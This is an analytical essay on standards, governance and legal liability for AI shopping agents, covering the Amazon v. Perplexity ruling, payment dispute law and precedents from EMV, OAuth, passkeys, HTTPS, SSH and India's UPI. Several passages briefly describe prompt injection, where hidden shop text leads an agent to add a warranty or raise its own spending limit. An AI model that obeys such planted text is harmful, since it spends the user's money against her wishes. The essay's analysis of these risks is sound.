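Two more efforts began in late summer 2026. Rain, a stablecoin technology company, joined Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other firms in the Agentic Payments Alliance, which aims to standardise authorization and risk management (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). Ant International, a payments company with roots in China's Alipay, is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Compatible protocols would leave agent platforms and marketplaces with less to integrate.

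| Body | Who votes | Merchants | Consumer groups and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance | Board and Sponsor members in the working groups, then the board on the final text | CVS Health and Amazon have board votes, and others can pay to join | Government members have no vote, and a consumer group would have to pay for Sponsor membership |
| EMVCo | Its six card-network owners | Can advise as associates | Can comment on drafts |

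CVS Health, which runs a pharmacy chain, gives retailers a voice at FIDO that they lack at EMVCo. But the 12 supporting board members quoted in the FIDO Alliance's announcement sell payment services, login software or security products, and none is primarily a retailer or speaks for consumers. Press releases tend to attract companies with something to sell, so the quotes are weak evidence of how the whole board would vote.

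Retailers had a more direct part in UCP, which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. OpenAI and Stripe launched ACP as its maintainers. Regulators do not vote on any of these protocols and instead act through payment law and orders such as the FTC's order on Mastercard's tokens.

Visa and Mastercard are involved in all four efforts. They chair FIDO's payments group, own a third of EMVCo between them, helped form the Agentic Payments Alliance and are working with Ant. Some of this is hard to avoid, since a shopping agent that can't pay by card is of little use to most people. But being in all four also makes the two networks less dependent on any one forum. If other FIDO members resist a proposal, the networks can pursue it at EMVCo or put it in their own rules, which merchants must accept to take their cards.

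The FIDO Alliance also plans to certify products. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues that standards are valuable only if companies implement them consistently and can prove it. The British card terminals that leaked PINs had passed their tests, which is a reason to ask who will pay the testers. Certification could also make it expensive for a small developer to offer an agent that shops accept.

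### Amazon and Perplexity

A shop that can identify an agent can also turn it away. Card networks generally require a shop that takes their cards to accept cards from every issuer, but the Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop refuse an agent even if its signature is valid.

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its store, and its main legal dispute over them is with the AI company Perplexity. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Every browser identifies itself to websites with a short text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the assistant was active, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the assistant from a human shopper.

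Amazon told Perplexity several times to stop. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string to avoid detection. Amazon sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) on October 31 and sued in November.

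Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney accepted that shoppers had given permission but held that Amazon had not. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

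On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026). To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

1. To access a computer means to enter it.
2. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon.
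3. The law applies to people and companies, and the assistant is a tool.
4. The shopper therefore accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, and Perplexity did not.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court found a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the company's users had agreed to the messages. Smith replied that the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. But Amazon also had a serious argument, because Perplexity's servers chose the assistant's next steps and Perplexity had advertised how independently the assistant worked.

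Smith limited the decision to hacking law and the facts in the record. The decision doesn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the ruling concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

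Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is back before the trial court, which hasn't decided it yet.

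The change to contract law could leave shoppers responsible for their agents' breaches. The reasoning that protects Perplexity treats Maria as the visitor, and she accepted Amazon's terms. If those terms forbid her agent, Amazon could penalize her for the breach, perhaps by suspending her account.

### Amazon and Meta

Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Amazon now tells Muse users in a pop-up that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violates the terms they agreed to.

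Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords, because they go into secure storage and the agent uses them from there. Both statements can be true, because the language model may never see Maria's password even though Meta's systems hold it.

Muse also runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If those computers connect to Amazon directly, Meta can't use the fact that most helped Perplexity. Amazon might then have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, though its pop-up relies on Amazon's terms.

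Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shopping agent has something in common with an app that advertises a restaurant's menu without asking, but also with a friend whom a customer sends to collect her dinner, and Hendrickson's argument applies less well to the friend.

Amazon also has money at stake. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product may ignore the sponsored results. It sells its own AI shopping tools as well. Its security concerns could still be valid, but the Ninth Circuit found its evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

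Amazon's role at FIDO is consistent with its blocking of agents. A reliable signature would let it admit the agents it has approved and exclude the rest without guessing their identity from their behaviour. The effect on competition depends on who may refuse an agent and for what reasons, which a signature doesn't determine.

### A stolen credential and a bad purchase

When a payment goes wrong, the first legal question is whether the customer authorised it. The table applies that question to Maria's order for road-running shoes at no more than $120.

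| What goes wrong | Did Maria authorise the payment? | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's credential and buys a coat | No | Her bank refunds her, and network rules divide the loss between issuer and merchant |
| The agent buys trail shoes | Probably yes | Maria, unless she can return them |
| Hidden text on the shop's page makes the agent add a $5 warranty | Probably yes | The shop, if she can prove the deception |
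| The agent pays $131 | Disputed | It depends on whether the bank or wallet had received her limit |

The networks' dispute rules make a similar distinction. An issuer can charge a payment back to the merchant for fraud, or for goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. A payment for trail shoes that match their listing fits neither category.

3-D Secure generally moves fraud losses from the shop to the card issuer, so a shop that sells to agents needs to know whether the card network treats an agent's token or mandate as equivalent authentication. Visa and Mastercard can decide that in their own rules, as they did when they shifted liability for chip cards.

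### American law

American law caps a credit card customer's liability for unauthorized use at $50. But use counts as unauthorized only if the person who made the payment had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer did not benefit from it. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone has permission to act for her. Maria registered her card with the agent, so her bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority even for a purchase she had forbidden.

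The debit card rules are harsher. If a customer gives someone her card details and permission to use them, and that person exceeds the permission, the official commentary makes her fully liable until she tells the bank to stop. Its examples are family members and co-workers. A separate provision protects her if a criminal obtained the details by fraud or robbery.

The commentary doesn't mention software. A bank could argue that Maria authorised the agent's company to make the payment, or that she made it herself using a tool. Either argument would leave her with the loss. The second argument resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet, though Smith's ruling on hacking law doesn't decide payment disputes. Maria could reply that a criminal who planted instructions in a web page made the payment through her agent. She would have a better case if the criminal took control of the agent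 than if his instructions only led it to make a bad purchase.

Contract law gives little help to a person whose AI agent makes a mistaken purchase. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets a person undo her own mistake if a shop's automated system gave her no chance to correct it, but this right doesn't cover mistakes made by her own agent. No federal law gives her a general right to return an online purchase.

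### European and British law

Under the EU's payment directive, a customer authorises a payment by consenting in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that she did, and a record that her card was used isn't necessarily enough. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She may have to cover up to €50 after a theft, or more if she was grossly negligent. British law is similar, with a limit of £35.

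Under these rules, it matters where Maria wrote her limit. If her bank received a mandate for $120, a payment of $131 is outside what she consented to. If she only typed the limit into a chat, the bank can say it followed the instructions it had. An EU rule also gives customers eight weeks to reclaim some payments they approved without knowing the exact amount, if the amount was more than they could reasonably expect. That rule would do little for a purchase below her limit.

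EU and British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. AP2 has no standard condition for "only if she can return them", but Maria could still send back the trail shoes under this right. She might have to pay the postage. The right doesn't cover made-to-measure goods or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so a mistaken travel booking is a bigger risk.

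In Britain, credit card issuers share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract when a customer buys something that costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending certain bank transfers, up to £85,000. That rule doesn't cover cards or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. Whether deceiving a person's agent counts as deceiving the person is untested.

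The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer regulator, said in March 2026 guidance that a business is responsible for its AI agents as it is for its staff. This helps a customer misled by a shop's own agent. The guidance's effect is less clear when an assistant acting for Maria makes an honest mistake.

### The agent's company

The company behind an agent is often the party best placed to prevent a bad purchase, because it chooses the model, writes the confirmation screen and decides when the agent must ask the user. Yet its terms may leave it liable for little of the loss. OpenAI's American terms, for example, have capped its liability to a consumer at $100 or the fees she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is larger. Under that cap, a customer who pays OpenAI nothing could recover at most $100 from it for a mistaken $900 flight.

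The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury, property damage and lost data, so they would not cover a wasted $110. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent company handles a million purchases a year, that 1% go wrong and that each mistake costs $30. The total loss is $300,000. An extra check would cost the company $100,000 and prevent half of the mistakes, saving $150,000. The check is worth buying for everyone together, but the company gains from it only if it bears more than

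$100,000 ÷ $150,000 = 67%

of the loss. Fear of losing customers might persuade it to pay anyway, provided customers can tell which agents make fewer mistakes.

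## What the four standards have in common, and the cases that differ

A company that bears little of a loss has little reason to pay to prevent it. The companies behind shopping agents are in this position, as many card issuers and app developers were. The table compares EMV, 3-D Secure, OAuth and FIDO on the most important property dropped in each. Repair times run from the year the weaker design appeared to the year a standards body published a fix.

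| | EMV chip cards | 3-D Secure | OAuth 2.0 | FIDO passkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Card networks wrote the options and issuers chose among them | Card networks wrote the messages and issuers chose the check | An open IETF group with editors from large platforms | The FIDO Alliance and W3C wrote the standards, and Apple and Google shipped syncing |
| Main dropped property | User verification: an unprotected PIN reply in Europe, no PIN on most American credit cards | User verification: weak passwords at first, later no visible check on most payments | Holder binding of access tokens | Holder binding to one device |
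| Whose cost that saved | Issuers | Issuers, then merchants, who lost fewer sales | App developers, and companies with many servers | Users, who no longer register every device |
| What drove adoption | A liability shift | A liability shift and lower fees | Access to users' data on large platforms | Support built into phones and browsers |
| Years until a standard repair | No fix for PIN checks done by the card by 2020, about 25 years on | 15 (2001 to 2016) | 8 (2012 to 2020) | None after 4 (since 2022) |
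| Did the repair become normal? | No. Few issuers compared the card's record with the terminal's | Partly in Europe, where the law requires it | No, except in some regulated banking | No repair exists |
| Where lock-in settled | The networks' rules and certified terminals | The card networks' rules and directories | The provider's API and app review | Credential managers, though less since transfers began |

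All four standards lost user verification or holder binding, the two properties that connect a credential to its rightful user. FIDO fits the pattern least well. Passkeys still resist phishing, unlike passwords and one-time codes, and syncing brought that protection to people who would never have bought a security key.

Payment tokens reverse the pattern. A plain card number works for anyone who copies it, but after 2014 the card networks used tokens to limit who could use it and where. They had a commercial reason, since tokens also strengthened their control over routing. Regulators, too, have restored properties that standards had dropped. Britain's open banking order led to bound OAuth tokens, and European law made issuers verify more of their customers online.

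### Who pays and who benefits

One explanation for the losses is that a property disappears when one party pays for it and another benefits. Let c be what the protection costs the party that chooses, B the losses it would prevent for everyone, and s the chooser's share of B. The chooser keeps the protection if sB is greater than c. Split incentives explain a dropped property only when

sB < c < B.

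If c is greater than B, the protection costs more than it is worth, and dropping it was sensible.

OAuth's bearer tokens fit this pattern well. They saved developers the work of signing requests, but the thieves who stole the Drift tokens in 2025 copied customers' records. *The 3DS Oracle* (2026) describes a similar split within the payments industry between the companies that benefit and those that bear the losses. Companies that sell 3-D Secure software to shops compete on fast checkouts, so they may let outsiders send too many queries. If criminals use those queries to work out card numbers, the card issuers pay for replacement cards, customer support and some of the fraud.

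The British chip cards fit the pattern less well. The banks saved about $70 million by choosing static cards, which is less than a third of British counterfeit fraud in 2008 alone. Better cards could have encrypted the PIN between terminal and card, so they might have paid for themselves quickly. Because the banks bore part of that fraud, their choice may have been a misjudgment as much as a way of passing on the cost.

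The American decision to leave out the PIN fits the pattern least well. Visa's rules left the cost of lost and stolen cards with the issuer, so the issuer would have paid for the PIN and also received most of the benefit. But if the PIN moved even a little of its customers' spending to other cards, the issuer could lose more in fees to rivals than it saved in fraud. If every issuer had introduced the PIN at the same time, customers would have had no easier card to switch to. British banks moved together and got their customers to use PINs. Competition between issuers can therefore remove a protection even when the company making the choice bears the losses, and a rule that binds all issuers at once can restore it.

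### Liability and technical merit

Liability rules seem to drive adoption more than technical merit does. SET was better engineered than 3-D Secure but failed, while 3-D Secure became one of the largest login systems in the world. iTnews' *Researchers slam 3-D Secure as insecure* quotes Murdoch and Anderson saying that it "got the economics right". According to *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*, 3-D Secure not only reduced merchants' liability but also lowered their interchange fees, because the networks treated these payments as if the cardholder were present.

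Technical merit also has little effect on whether a protocol initially spreads where no liability rule exists. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared internet protocols that spread with ones that didn't. They concluded that good technical design has "minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors". The most important factors were meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit before everyone else joined. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious flaws, partly because existing programs could use it without changes.

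OAuth 2.0 is the worst fit for the liability explanation. No rule moved losses to companies that refused to use it. Developers adopted it because Google, Facebook and others required it for access to their users' data. The explanation also fits American shops poorly. 3-D Secure offered them a liability shift, but most declined because they expected to lose more in abandoned sales than they would save in fraud.

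Thaler and Aboba's more general rule covers all these cases better. A protocol spreads most easily when the people who must install it also gain the most from it. A liability shift can create that gain, and so can access to Gmail. A network that can rewrite its contracts can create the gain on a date it chooses, while an open standards group usually has to wait for it to appear.

### Registries, token services and key stores

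A third explanation is that whoever runs the registry, token service or key store ends up in control. Mastercard's vault allowed it to refuse rival networks the card numbers they needed. Google uses a list of approved apps to control which programs can read Gmail, and the passkey features a person can use depend on her credential manager.

EMV chip cards fit the pattern worst. Each issuer holds the secret keys of its own cards, so only the issuer can approve payments on them. But the card networks controlled the standard and chose the date of the American liability shift, through contracts that every issuer and acquirer had to accept to process their cards.

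The explanation also depends on how hard it is to switch providers. A firm that runs a registry or a key store gains lasting control only if moving to another one is difficult. Apple has held its users' passkeys since 2022, but its control over those users weakened once they could transfer the passkeys to another company's app.

### HTTPS

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. For about 20 years, most websites didn't use it. HTTPS required a certificate linking a site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities usually charged for certificates, and site owners installed and renewed them by hand.

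In September 2015 a new authority, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates to software that requests and renews them automatically. Its first sponsors were Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust, an existing certificate company. Internet Security Research Group (2025), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of Firefox users' connections rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Chrome's figures as 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Different users and platforms may explain the gap between the browsers, but both series climbed steeply and then levelled off.

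Browser makers were also pressing sites to encrypt at the same time. Chrome began marking every unencrypted page "Not Secure" in 2018, and browsers offered a faster version of the web's protocol only over encrypted connections. Because these changes overlapped, the figures don't show how much of the rise in encryption came from free certificates and how much from the warnings. Much of the rise came before 2018, so the label on every unencrypted page can't be the only cause.

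Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, found that many of the remaining sites could have switched easily but had never given it attention. Some used HTTP only for an instant before redirecting visitors to an encrypted page. The label didn't appear during that instant, even though an attacker could hijack the connection. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) add in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label appeared only after people's data was exposed, and that many people didn't notice it.

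Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. When Google tested the warning on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one a week. In 2015, more than half of page visits were unencrypted, so the same warning would have appeared far more often. Widespread encryption made the strict rule bearable, so shipping first and securing later worked in this case, but it took about three decades from the first encrypted web pages.

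HTTPS involved compromises too. Chrome's new default doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because those sites can't easily get a certificate. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fake shop at sh0es.example can get a valid certificate. Some certificate authorities check a company's records and sell it a certificate that includes its name, but Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying that name prominently in 2019.

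Let's Encrypt has become the largest authority by number of certificates without gaining much power over sites. Its method for requesting certificates is an open standard, as APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) notes, so a site can move to another authority that supports it. Browser makers have more control because they choose which authorities to trust. Let's Encrypt could launch only because IdenTrust, which browsers already trusted, vouched for its certificates. Because Chrome had most of the users, its developers could help push the web towards HTTPS and, in 2018, end the prospects of Token Binding.

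### SSH

SSH, or Secure Shell, lets an administrator control a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Tatu Ylönen wrote it at a Finnish university in 1995 after an attacker collected passwords from the network there. Older tools such as Telnet sent passwords unencrypted. SSH replaced them for administering servers without dropping its encryption, and it lets users log in with a key pair instead of a password.

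The same person often runs both ends of an SSH connection, so an administrator who installs it on a server and a laptop gets the full benefit that day, even if nobody else uses it. SET was useless until shoppers, shops and banks had all installed it. SSH also avoids SET's certificates. The first time a user connects to a server, the program normally shows a fingerprint of the server's key and asks whether to trust it. Few people check the fingerprint, so an impostor can succeed on that first connection. Afterwards the program remembers the key and warns if it changes.

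The first version of SSH had security flaws, but Thaler and Aboba list it among the protocols that survived such flaws because their designers could revise them. The IETF published the second version as a standard in 2006, 11 years after the original. OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, removed the old version completely in 2017. American payment terminals, by contrast, kept accepting the magnetic stripe, so criminals could still use it years after nearly all of the cards had chips.

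No company controls who may use SSH. Each server keeps its own list of accepted keys, and a user can switch programs without asking anyone. This supports the registry explanation, since SSH also has no central registry. But SSH is a weak precedent for payments. Its users are mostly professionals, often managing their own machines, and it involves no merchants, refunds or disputes over who approved a purchase.

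### India's UPI

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between Indian bank accounts within seconds. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the system and writes its rules under the supervision of the Reserve Bank of India. UPI began in 2016 and handled a record 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, or nearly 800 million a day, according to NPCI data quoted in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026).

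To make an ordinary payment, Maria would use a phone she had registered with the system, check the payee and amount, and enter a PIN. UPI therefore had holder binding, transaction binding and user verification while it grew to that size. American card issuers had judged PINs too inconvenient for credit cards, but an Indian bank didn't risk losing customers to competitors by requiring one, because the rule applied to every bank.

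Security was probably not why UPI spread. Since 2020 merchants have generally paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments, and cheap smartphones reached much of the population in the same years. The RBI reports that the volume of all digital payments in India grew 33-fold from 2016 to 2025, and attributes the growth to smartphones, public infrastructure and growing trust. UPI shows that strong checks can coexist with rapid adoption, but not that they cause it.

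Since 2022 even UPI has let customers make small payments from a preloaded balance without a PIN. Its strong checks also don't guarantee informed consent. Fraudsters sent requests for money and told victims they would receive money by entering their PIN. In October 2025 NPCI ended requests for money between individuals across the network. By contrast, the signature and the magnetic stripe survived the arrival of chip cards in America, where no single body could order every bank and merchant to change.

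NPCI operates UPI's central system and sets its rules, but this hasn't prevented concentration among the apps that customers use. PhonePe and Google Pay handle most UPI payments. In 2020 NPCI announced a cap of 30% on any one app's share of payments, then repeatedly postponed it.

NPCI has also moved towards payments by agents. In October 2025 it began a pilot with the payment company Razorpay that let people pay through ChatGPT, according to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* (2025). That month it also issued a circular on payments by connected devices and software, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025). NPCI then prepared the Unified Agent Protocol, which would register and verify agents and let them make small payments without separate approval for each one. If the protocol goes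 ahead, India would be among the first countries with a national system for agent payments, according to the Reuters story *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The protocol would build on two existing features. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, and Reserve Pay lets her set money aside for several later payments. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that banks currently limit each reservation to about $105 for up to 90 days, though the limits could change for agents. The bank enforces the limit on what an agent can spend from a reservation. If Maria reserves $100 for groceries and her agent misreads her instructions, it could spend the $100 on the wrong groceries, but it can't take more than $100 from that reservation.

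NPCI planned to launch the protocol on September 10, 2026, but told the industry late the night before that it would wait. Five people with knowledge of the decision said the Reserve Bank hadn't yet cleared it, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The unresolved questions include how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong. Google, OpenAI and Stripe released their protocols without needing a regulator's approval, so developers could use them before those questions were settled. The Indian route may settle liability before launch, but it brings months of delay and relies heavily on one regulator's judgement.

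### Objections to forecasting from this record

The strength of the pattern depends partly on how the cases were chosen. EMV, 3-D Secure, OAuth and FIDO all survived, and people know their histories partly because researchers found interesting flaws in them. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had been drawn at random. If half of all successful standards dropped an important property, four chosen at random would all have done so only one time in 16. HTTPS and SSH also have a selection problem, because they were included as successes.

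Failures also take time to recognise. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before deciding that an average protocol has failed. AP2 first appeared in September 2025, so its lack of public deployment is still only weak evidence of failure.

Regulation makes it hard to combine the older cases into one body of evidence. Under the same chip card standard, Britain adopted PINs and America adopted signatures, and online card payments developed differently in Europe and America after Europe required strong authentication. A forecast based on one country's history could fail in another, or in the same country after the law changes.

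Software also changes faster than plastic cards and terminals. MCP had five versions in 20 months, and its maintainers replaced their preferred way of registering clients after eight months. American merchants needed years and billions of dollars to install chip terminals. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but it applies less to OAuth, which was always software. Six years after the IETF published a standard for certificate-bound tokens, ordinary access tokens can still be bearer tokens. About 40% of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found required no credentials, although OAuth software was freely available.

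The number of companies that must act seems to matter more than the material. Google could update Chrome and a bank can add a back-end check on its own, but binding OAuth tokens takes several parties. Repairs to agent protocols will be quick where one company controls the relevant software, and probably slow where thousands of shops or tool developers have to change theirs.

The hardest objection is that an agent, unlike a card, can be deceived, for example by a shop's product description that could lead it to raise its own spending limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's paper, makes the related point that existing commerce security largely relies on a person consenting directly at the point of sale.

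People are easy to deceive too, so they offer a partial precedent for agents. Strong authentication didn't stop criminals from tricking European customers into approving transfers themselves. Agents could make this problem worse, since one hidden instruction might mislead every copy of a model that reads it. They could also make parts of it easier to solve, because a developer can enforce a spending limit in code that persuasion can't change. The history of cards and logins doesn't give a reliable estimate of which effect will be larger.

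### Payments as a model for AI standards

Some people want to use payments as a model well beyond shopping agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body for testing and auditing AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that payment standards are useful because they turn a broad question of trust into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. EMVCo takes a similar approach to agents. It says it is following the philosophy behind 3-D Secure and payment tokens, which is to write specifications that work with other industry standards.

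PYMNTS also published a more optimistic account of the competing protocols in January 2026. *There's a New Standards War Brewing Around Identity, Data and Payments* argues that Google's UCP and AP2 and other new payment and data standards reinforce one another. Technically they can, and AP2 already works as an extension of UCP. But Visa's and Mastercard's systems also had to work together at the same shops, and each company still used its own rules to protect its business.

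The British chip terminals that leaked PINs had passed Visa's evaluation, but their makers had chosen and paid the testers. This shows a risk of basing trust on tests. According to PYMNTS, AI developers already disagree over who should evaluate their models and how often, and the answer could matter as much as what the tests cover.

AI agents need re-testing more often than payment terminals did, because a terminal's hardware usually stays the same for years after approval, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. If an agent passed a test in March and its developer changed the model in April, the certificate would describe the old version. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that American agencies re-test AI systems as they change and that independent bodies accredit the organisations that assess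 them.

Payments also have an unusually good measure of failure. Cardholders notice strange charges and complain, so issuers can express fraud in cents per $100 of spending and compare one method with another. Many of the dangers that worry AI developers would produce no such complaint. Shopping agents can fail in both ways. A stolen credential will show up as a disputed payment, but a buyer won't complain that her agent ignored a better pair of shoes if she never learns of it.
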